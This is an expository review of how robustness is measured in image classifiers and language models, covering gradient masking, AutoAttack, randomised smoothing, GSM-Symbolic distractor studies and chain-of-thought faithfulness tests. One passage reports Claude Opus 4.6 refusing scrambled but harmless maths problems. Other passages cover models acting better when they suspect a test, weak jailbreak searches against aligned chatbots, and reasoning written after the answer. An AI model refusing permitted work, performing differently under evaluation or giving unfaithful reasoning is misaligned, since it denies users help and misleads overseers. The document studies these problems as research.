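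An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 80% against its designers' own attack, which used the network's weights, but only 67% against images crafted on a different network. The adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five signs, so the checklist is not a conclusive test. Some researchers have treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not mask gradients, though Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

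### AutoAttack

Even without masking, a badly tuned attack can make a model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in ordinary projected gradient descent.

The trouble with the loss is easy to see in an example. Suppose a classifier gives its three leading labels scores of 300, 100 and 50. Converted to probabilities, the second label gets about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that most networks use. The computer rounds it to zero, rounds the first probability to one, and finds a gradient of zero. Dividing every score by 100 changes no decision, but the leading label's probability becomes 82% and the gradient returns. Croce and Hein therefore use a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image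 it is

loss = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. It equals −0.8 in the example both before and after the division.

The choice of loss can make a large difference to an attack's success. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% accuracy on clean images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of the attack, and 41.16% under a version with the new loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from recent papers and compared the results with the published figures.

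| Component | How it searches | Published figures it lowered, out of 49 | Largest shortfall against the best component, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Follows the gradient and adjusts its own step size | 21 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | The same, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels | 45 | under 12 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 39 | 59 |
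| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses no gradients | 17 | 70 |

AutoAttack's strongest single component beat the published figure in 45 of 49 cases. The full combination beat it in 48, by more than ten points in 13 of them. In the remaining case, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a figure that the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a long search.

Each component also finds failures that the others miss. Square Attack was often weak on photographs, but it lowered all nine published robust accuracies on MNIST. Against one CIFAR-10 model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, the four components left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% when run separately. Together they left 18.50%, because some succeeded on images where others failed. Using only FAB would have revealed no weakness, since 79.28% was the model's accuracy on clean images.

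Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It remains the main protocol for adversarially trained image classifiers in 2026, according to Huang and colleagues. Its settings are fixed, so it can't adapt to a defence with an unusual design.

### Randomised purification, measured again and again

Diffusion-based purification has such a design. It adds noise meant to wash out the perturbation in an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its designers' 2022 tests. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites two later evaluations that measured 46.84% and 45.83%.

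Part of the overestimate came from the standard tool, AutoAttack. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in the version meant for randomised defences. It accepted an input as adversarial as soon as the model misclassified it once, but a randomised model can misclassify an input once by chance. Suppose the model mislabels an unaltered photograph in 10% of runs, and the worst perturbation would raise this to 60%. If the model happens to mislabel the unaltered photograph on the first try, the program keeps that photograph and stops searching. On the final run, with new noise, the model will probably label it correctly, and the photograph counts towards robust accuracy.

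Liu and colleagues changed the program to run the model 20 times on each candidate and keep the candidate with the lowest accuracy. They also measured accuracy under projected gradient descent with 20 steps and 10 noise draws per step.

| Purification method | AutoAttack as distributed | AutoAttack after the repair | 20 steps, ten draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
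| Smaller model, noise added while denoising | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Smaller model, no noise added while denoising | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

With more computation, 200 steps and 20 draws, DiffPure's figure fell again, to 48.93%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the same increase lowered another purification model's figure from 46.92% to 35.31%. That test took about seven days on eight graphics processors for 1,024 images, so the computing available to the tester may limit how low a published figure goes.

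Averaging over noise draws still doesn't find the worst perturbation. Liu and Wei explain that the averaged attack optimises against the average of many versions of the model, while the final test uses a single version with its own noise. Perturbations computed under two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and the averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack on the version under test.

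Both groups therefore fixed the noise, so that the attack and the final test used the same draw. In Liu and Wei's experiment on CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy under projected gradient descent from 71.9% to 23.7%, whereas averaging over random draws had reduced it only to 59.3%. Liu and colleagues fixed the noise in stages for one of the smaller models. Its accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew none of the noise, 45.41% when the attacker knew only the noise added at the start, 35.25% when the attacker knew only the noise added during denoising, and 16.80% when the attacker knew both.

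The two groups interpret the gap differently. Liu and Wei attribute it to gradient masking. Liu and colleagues think randomness gives some real protection, because an attack aimed at 128 known noise draws at once did much less damage than an attack on one, which suggests that no single perturbation works against every draw. Both readings can be right for different purposes. An attacker who can't predict the noise has to beat the random system, so the higher figures, from the strongest averaged attack available, are the ones that matter for security. A researcher who wants to know whether the diffusion model removes perturbations should use the fixed-noise figures, which are much lower.

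Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64. The protection that remains under fixed noise seems to come from compression. Purification brings nearby images closer together, within a radius of 0.24 instead of 1.00, which weakens a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. These results also bear on classifiers with a similar clean-up step, such as the strongest diffusion classifiers, although their clean-up procedure is different.

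### Certified robustness

Randomness can also support a proof. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that labels an image by majority vote. The program adds random noise from a bell curve of width σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most common label. Purification normally uses one draw, whereas smoothing combines thousands. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if f gives the winning label with probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

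R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof uses the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability p, the one whose vote falls fastest as the image moves divides the space of images with a flat boundary. After a move of length r, its vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p therefore also keeps its vote above one half within that distance.

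With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64. This guarantee covers an ℓ2 budget, which allows only a small change to each pixel when every pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74, far more than 0.64. The guarantee only covers changes of just under 3/255 to every value. The program estimates p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of error, which the tester chooses in advance. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often need much more computation to run, or do worse under attack than adversarially trained networks.

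A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, and the two are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with another kind of certificate, which guaranteed at least 93.32% accuracy for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The network's designers had reported 96.38% under their own attack, which overestimated robust accuracy even though their certificate was sound.

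A certificate from randomized smoothing is not evidence about reasoning. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, and its formula depends only on how often the classifier gives the winning label under random noise. A classifier that answers "3" for every image always gives the winning label, so its certified radius is unlimited. The certificate also guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct, which is how Tramèr and colleagues could find a provably robust network that kept its label after the digit in the image had changed.

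### Weak searches on text

Gradient searches work much less well on text, because words can't change by small amounts. The gradient shows which way to nudge the numbers that represent a word, but the nudged numbers usually don't correspond to any word. Trying every possible sequence is rarely feasible either, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten.

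Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether standard text attacks were strong enough to measure robustness. Two such attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had succeeded at most 8% of the time in making Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output, produce toxic words. This could mean that the training had made Vicuna robust or that the attacks were weak.

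To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built harmless test cases with a guaranteed solution. They took short pieces of Wikipedia text, put many token sequences in front of each (up to a million, chosen at random when there were too many to try them all), and recorded how GPT-2, a small older language model, continued the text. After "Barack", for example, it almost always writes "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket is likely. For each piece of text, the researchers picked the rarest continuation they had seen as the target, so they knew that some sequence produced it. They then tested whether each attack could find one.

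| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The brute-force row is 100% by construction. The better attack missed almost nine in ten solutions that were known to exist, so its failure on a chatbot was almost no evidence that the chatbot was robust. Carlini and colleagues found further support for this conclusion by attacking models that accept images as well as text, including some built on Vicuna. Pixels can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient searches work on them, and these attacks succeeded every time.

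Researchers can check any search method this way before drawing conclusions from its failures. The check matters for the comparison between models that reason in vectors and models that reason in words, because the discrete tokens probably weakened the attack on the second group. Testing the attack on planted solutions for each model would show by how much.

The chatbots in that study date from 2023, and researchers have developed other automated searches since. But *Position*, whose 2026 version Carlini co-wrote, maintains that people still find worse failures in language models than automated searches do. In image classifiers, automated attacks found worse failures than people did, and they gave testers a repeatable estimate of the worst case. An estimate that depends on the ingenuity of human testers is harder to reproduce or compare.

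The paper traces much of the difficulty to definitions. Image attacks have a budget, a limit on the size of the change, because the correct label depends on the picture and a small change leaves it the same. A rule that a model must never produce harmful text applies to every input, so it sets no natural limit on the changes a tester should try. Whether an attack succeeded is also a matter of judgement, and testers often use a second language model to decide. Some testers count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the two make the same mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later tester may be unable to repeat the measurement.

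One reply to this pessimism is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. *Position* accepts this for typical cases but holds that the worst case has barely improved. It recommends that researchers who want to understand models, rather than demonstrate a danger, study narrow, precisely defined problems. Mathematics problems with a five-token prefix fit that description because the attack's length is fixed and the correct answer is known, though the search for the worst prefix is still imperfect.

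### When the model suspects a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that someone may be testing them. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and a stronger search for attacks would not correct this.

A remark of this kind does not show that the model changed its behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real use, which would also require knowing how often it voices the same suspicion in ordinary conversations. Suspicion also cannot give a model an ability it lacks. If a model cannot solve a reworded arithmetic problem, guessing that the problem comes from a benchmark will not enable it to, although the guess might change how much effort it makes or how literally it takes the wording.

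Perturbation tests compare a model's answers to an original and an altered input, which gives them some protection against errors that arise when a model treats its input as a test. If the model does this equally often for both inputs, it is less likely to explain a difference between the answers. The comparison becomes misleading when the perturbation itself reveals the test. A string of random characters, or a remark about the age of a shop in a question about pencils, looks like something a tester would write. Irrelevant sentences in a real document may still mislead a model that ignores the remark for that reason. Testers can look for this problem by comparing how often the model mentions a test with and without the perturbation, and by including changes that ordinary users make, such as typing errors.

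## Whether errors on altered problems show a lack of reasoning

A language model may solve a problem about Lena's three boxes of pencils but get it wrong when the text also mentions when the shop opened. Many researchers have concluded from errors like this that the model does not reason, and that it solved the original problem only by matching it to similar problems in its training data. They argue that a solver that reasons would give the same answer to both versions, because the added detail does not affect the answer.

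Errors on altered problems show a lack of reasoning if a system that can reason would not make them and if the alterations leave the meaning and difficulty of the problems unchanged. Critics dispute both claims. People who can reason still make arithmetic mistakes, misread sentences or take an irrelevant remark for a hint. An alteration meant to be harmless may also make a problem harder or change what it asks.

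The argument predates today's chatbots. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of a reading-comprehension test, and the scores of published systems fell sharply. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and language models again did worse.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known version of the argument comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions that keep each answer a whole number. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, placing eight worked examples before every question.

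Scores varied from set to set, although the steps needed to solve each question stayed the same. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new sets, usually above it. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding conditions to a question, such as a discount on a phone bill above ten dollars, lowered accuracy further.

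The most cited result comes from adding irrelevant details, or distractors, to math problems. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on such questions, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor, the stronger models' accuracy did not recover, although some weaker models improved a lot.

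Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They define reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so reciting a remembered solution does not count.

### Chance and larger numbers

Several critics have re-examined the statistics. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that the variation between sets is what chance would produce. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, its score on N questions has a standard deviation of

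√( N · p · (1 − p) )

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new sets. At that accuracy, the binomial standard deviation for a set of 100 questions is 3.8 points. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores should differ by chance by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 17 points, slightly more than the 15 that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

This calculation assumes that a model can solve one version of a question and fail another, which is what troubled Mirzadeh and colleagues. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such failures partly to arithmetic. They point out that translating a word problem into a series of sums takes reasoning, but they regard doing the sums as mechanical. When they gave two of the models plain additions, accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer and the additions required more carrying.

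The new questions also seem to contain larger numbers. The original question in Mirzadeh and colleagues' example has 62 toys, but the template draws a number between 100 and 500. From the addition results, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that question's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual loss of 5.9 points on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and both estimates rest on a single template.

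Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question did not count as 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. The numbers in the new questions were indeed larger overall. To measure how much arithmetic a question might demand, they added up the logarithms of the numbers written in digits:

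γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The kiwi problem uses the numbers 44 and 58, which give a γ of about 3.4. If they were 440 and 580, γ would be about 5.4. With γ taken into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

They then tried four other ways of prompting those eight models. Two asked for programs that a computer would run, which removes most of the arithmetic. The other two reworded the worked examples, and one of these also had the model list the given quantities before solving. The results differed between models:

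- Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote programs, which points to arithmetic.
- Gemma-2b did worse with reworded examples but not when it listed the quantities first. Długosz and colleagues suspect that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the original prompt format, and larger numbers explained little of the loss. For these two, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.
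- Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all when the examples were reworded, so an unfamiliar format seems to have disrupted it.

These results weaken the general claim, but it may still be true of some models. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a loss of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small on tests of this size. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and did not repeat the distractor experiment.

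### Distractors that may not be irrelevant

A school problem rarely mentions that five kiwis are small unless it matters, so a solver might suppose that they should be left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this explains the drop in accuracy. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the distractor questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors for 945 GSM-Symbolic questions. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 that it judged truly irrelevant.

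On the full set, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o, so its drop must have nearly disappeared because of the choice of distractors, not because the models were better.

The choice of distractors is open to question because a language model made it. A remark that one language model takes to be relevant is likely to mislead others, so the filter may have removed the distractors on which models reason badly. For example, it rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which most people would probably ignore when asked about bags today. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the distractors, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. The drop was indistinguishable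 from zero with either judge, but people still need to solve the questions to show which remarks mislead them.

### Larger tests in 2026

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested distractors in Bengali, a language with much less training text than English. They started from 1,250 word problems and had a language model write only the added sentences, which kept the original wording intact. A second check by GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training left 3,685 altered problems, with 2.7 distractors each on average. They used three kinds of distractor, which in Lena's problem could look like this:

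- a quantity belonging to someone else, such as "Omar has 5 boxes";
- a different property of the same objects, such as "each box weighs 200 grams";
- an event that changes nothing, such as "Lena thought about buying 2 more boxes but decided not to".

Quantities belonging to someone else caused the most errors. The table shows accuracy on the larger of the two problem sets.

| Model and method | Original problems | With distractors | Average length of answer, with distractors |
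|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chain of thought | 53.7% | 13.0% | 710 tokens |
| Gemma 3 12B, chain of thought | 72.3% | 48.7% | 612 tokens |
| Gemma 3 12B, asked for a graph | 74.2% | 61.1% | 299 tokens |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained to write graphs | 78.8% | 66.8% | 356 tokens |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning model | 78.2% | 63.1% | 3,522 tokens |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning model | 81.1% | 66.9% | 3,534 tokens |

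Across both problem sets, the reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points while writing about five times as many tokens as the standard models. Extended reasoning therefore reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

The two middle rows for Gemma 3 use a method that Al Nazi and colleagues devised. The model writes the solution as a graph of quantities and operations and marks each quantity as relevant or not, and a program then computes the answer. Without any extra training, this format cut Gemma's loss from 23.6 points under chain-of-thought prompting to 13.1. Nearly half of the original loss therefore came from how the model had to set out its answer, and an error in one format is weak evidence that the model cannot tell relevant quantities from irrelevant ones.

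All of these models are small. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes stronger ones and uses harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a competition for strong US secondary-school students. It leaves the mathematics unchanged but scrambles the text in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The model is told how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, both open models.

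Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to misclassify the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. Refusals and wrong answers lower the score equally, so the average alone would have made Claude seem to reason about as badly as a model with 7 billion parameters.

The benchmark measures the ability to read rearranged text as much as mathematical ability. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1% with the same change. The mathematical problems were the same, but scattering the letters breaks up the tokens that a model reads. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they tested only models.

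Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, graded the alterations by strength. Starting from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic, Golsefid built 4,473 tests in seven families, each with five levels. A model "collapses" at the lowest level k for which

accuracy at level k < 0.80 × accuracy on the unaltered questions

When the questions contained irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the small phi4-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini never collapsed. All four collapsed when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the question, such as a false message from an administrator. That second failure concerns which instruction a model obeys, not whether it can solve the problem.

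Large drops reported for distracting text can also depend on how scores are averaged. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents, old chat conversations or misleading text written for each question to 11 existing benchmarks, and found drops of up to 80%. The 80% drop was for a distilled model with 8 billion parameters and was calculated with the harmonic mean, an average that one very low score can pull down. The model's score on a test of using tools for a shop's customers fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

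Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on mathematics. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 87.7% to 83.2% with the misleading text. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 84.4% to 69.8%, and on questions that require combining several documents it fell from 84.0% to 33.0%. Losing track of which documents to trust is a serious practical weakness, but it differs from being unable to carry out a calculation.

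These results are fairly clear for models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. The best of them lost little accuracy on school and competition mathematics when the alteration left the task clear, while small open models often lost a third of their accuracy or more. Drops of 50% or 65% are evidence about the strongest systems only if those systems were in the test.

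### Passing without reasoning

A high score on altered problems is no more conclusive than a low one. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates and thousands of questions made from them, so newer models may have learned from them. Developers can also train directly against distractors. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had a single model play two roles. In one it wrote misleading hints for a problem, and in the other it solved the problem with the hint in view. Its reward for writing a hint was

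(share of correct answers without the hint) − (share of correct answers with it)

so it gained most from hints that spoiled problems it could normally solve. The training raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7 to 10 points, depending on the size of the model. After such training, good performance with distractors could reflect better reasoning or a learned habit of distrusting added sentences, and a test that uses the same kind of sentence can't tell which.

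Hints written by the 4-billion-parameter version also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points, even though it had learned to write them by trying to mislead itself.

A model can also do well on questions with distractors without reasoning, by ignoring every odd detail and carrying out the usual calculation. It will do badly when the odd detail makes the question unanswerable. Golsefid tested for this with questions that have an impossible premise, where the right response is to say so. The three models run by OpenAI and Google did this in only 7% to 8% of cases and generally computed a number in the others. They were much better at noticing that a question lacked essential information, and all four models tested scored 92% to 95% on those questions.

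This resembles the digit classifiers that kept their label after the digit had changed, and it may be better evidence of routine calculation than the errors with kiwis. It also has an explanation other than a lack of reasoning, since pupils learn to play along with unrealistic word problems. The weakest model, phi4-mini, flagged 47% of the impossible premises. Golsefid used a language model to score these answers and calls for human checks.

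### Following an altered question through the network

Two recent papers examine how an alteration affects a model's internal processing before it answers. For *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, from typing errors to shuffled words, and fed them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured how much the generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how poorly the models predicted the passage, with higher numbers meaning worse predictions.

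The two output measures often disagreed. In GPT-2, replacing 30% of the tokens and replacing 30% of the words changed the generated text about equally, by 0.58 and 0.57, but the model's surprise was 8.6 in one case and 7.4 in the other. Raising the share of text replaced with random characters from 30% to 50% increased the change in the generated text from 0.88 to 0.93 but lowered the surprise from 7.2 to 6.7, so a tester with only the surprise score would have concluded that the heavier damage did less harm.

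Measuring the internal activations gave a third ordering. Shuffling words left GPT-2's activations comparatively similar to the originals, while typing errors changed them a great deal. Some of that difference is an artefact, because a misspelled word splits into different tokens and the comparison then matches activations from different parts of the text. Chan and colleagues also applied activation patching to single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Restoring the heads that tend to repeat the tokens they attend to undid the most damage, but they caution that this is a correlation. They conclude that a claim about robustness can mislead if it rests on one behavioural or internal measure. The experiments involve predicting text, not solving problems, so they bear on the method more than on reasoning.

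In October 2026 Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), examined questions with right answers. They took 500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each in six rewritten versions, and ran them through Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. Of the rewrites of questions that Qwen had answered correctly, 8.1% led to a wrong answer. Three numbers predicted which ones:

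- the margin, or how far the correct option's score was ahead of the best wrong one before the rewrite;
- the size of the change in the activations when it entered a late stretch of layers;
- the factor by which this change grew or shrank on the way through.

For Qwen, risk rankings based on the three numbers placed a rewrite that failed above one that did not about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for rankings based on the margin alone. Many of the errors therefore occurred on questions where the model was already close to choosing another option.

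Whether the answer changed depended on the direction of the shift in activations as well as its size. Suppose the correct option leads by 2 points, and each unit of movement towards the runner-up reduces that lead by one point. Moving 3 units in that direction flips the answer, but moving 5 units at right angles to it leaves the lead at 2. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of direction on 72 rewritten problems that Qwen had answered wrongly. Moving Qwen's activations halfway back towards those for the original wording corrected 51.4% of the answers, while moving them equally far in random directions corrected 2.8%.

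Hu and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. If the new wording had kept the model from understanding the question, the errors should have persisted when the options were reordered. These failures look more like close decisions that were changed by a particular combination of wording and layout. This applies to models that answer without writing out any reasoning, as Hu and colleagues had Qwen do.

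Their experiment also shows how hard it is to rewrite a question without changing its meaning. They had an AI system audit 600 of the rewrites under a strict standard, and it accepted only 261 as preserving the task. The rejected rewrites caused errors 7.4% of the time and the accepted ones 8.6%, so changed meanings probably don't explain most of the failures. The researchers call the audit preliminary.

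### Controls that would tell the causes apart

An error on an altered problem has several possible causes, and each predicts a different result when the tester changes one more thing.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Ask the unaltered question many times | The model fails it about as often as the altered one |
| Recall of a published problem | Write new problems of the same kind, with numbers of the same size | Accuracy is lower on the new problems, even without distractors |
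| Arithmetic | Have the model write a program and run it | The error disappears |
| Ambiguity | Have people solve the altered problem | People give the same "wrong" answer |
| Misreading | Have the model restate the problem before solving it | The restatement is already wrong |
| Distraction | Have the model mark which quantities matter | Accuracy recovers |
| Faulty reasoning | Apply all of the above | The model restates the problem correctly but still plans the wrong steps |

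A tester needs several of these controls together, because each one changes more than its target. Asking for a program also imposes a new format, and an unfamiliar format was enough to make Llama-3-8B return empty answers. Marking the quantities hints that some of them may not matter, which the original question did not do. To test for recall, the tester has to change names and numbers separately, since larger numbers can cause the same drop in accuracy as reliance on memorised answers.

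The controls also need questions that the model solves by a clear margin before they are altered. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that almost any alteration can change a close decision, so errors on close questions would be weak evidence about the particular alteration. When a model writes out its steps, a reader can often see the mistake, such as o1-mini subtracting five kiwis, but this shows where the reasoning failed only if the answer depended on those steps.

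## Whether changing the written reasoning tests its faithfulness

Nothing in the way a language model generates text ensures that its written steps match the computation behind its answer. When o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis, its steps seemed to show where it went wrong, but the model may have favoured 185 before it wrote anything and then produced steps that lead there. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

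Researchers use two kinds of perturbation test to check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. In one, they edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In the other, the hint test, they plant a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether a model that adopts it mentions the suggestion.

### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the edits still in use. They gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters questions from eight multiple-choice tests, sampled 100 chains of thought per question, and altered them in four ways:

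- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences had no effect on it.
- They had a language model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, and let the first model continue from there. One question asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After an edit turned 24% into 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, a wrong option.
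- They reworded the reasoning, in case its exact phrasing carried information that people can't see.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, to see whether extra room for computation was enough by itself.

Rewording barely changed accuracy, and the dots did not raise it, so the benefit of reasoning seemed to come from the meaning of the sentences. The effects of the first two edits varied greatly from test to test. The table shows the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all possible edit positions.

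| Test | Changed when cut short | Changed by an added mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model answered 96% of questions correctly without written reasoning, so the reasoning could raise accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

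Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully, at least on tasks they can already do. They acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and noted that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer first and then accurately describe how it got there.

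### One wrong sum

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, used a problem that shows why counting changed answers can mislead. Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and he then gives away half of the total. He gets 42 buttons, which makes 56, and ends up with 28. The researchers changed 56 to 54 in a partly written solution and asked a model to finish it. A model can respond in at least these ways:

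| Response to the wrong sum | Final answer | Verdict if the tester counts changed answers | Verdict if the tester counts correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores 54 and works from the question | 28 | Unfaithful | Robust |
| Points out that 42 + 14 is 56 and continues | 28 | Unfaithful | Robust |
| Halves 54 | 27 | Faithful | Not robust |

GPT-4o-mini halved 54. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the altered sum a typo and corrected it. A model that corrects the sum has evidently read the altered step, which is some evidence that it uses its written reasoning. But a test that compares only final answers can't distinguish this model from one that ignored the step.

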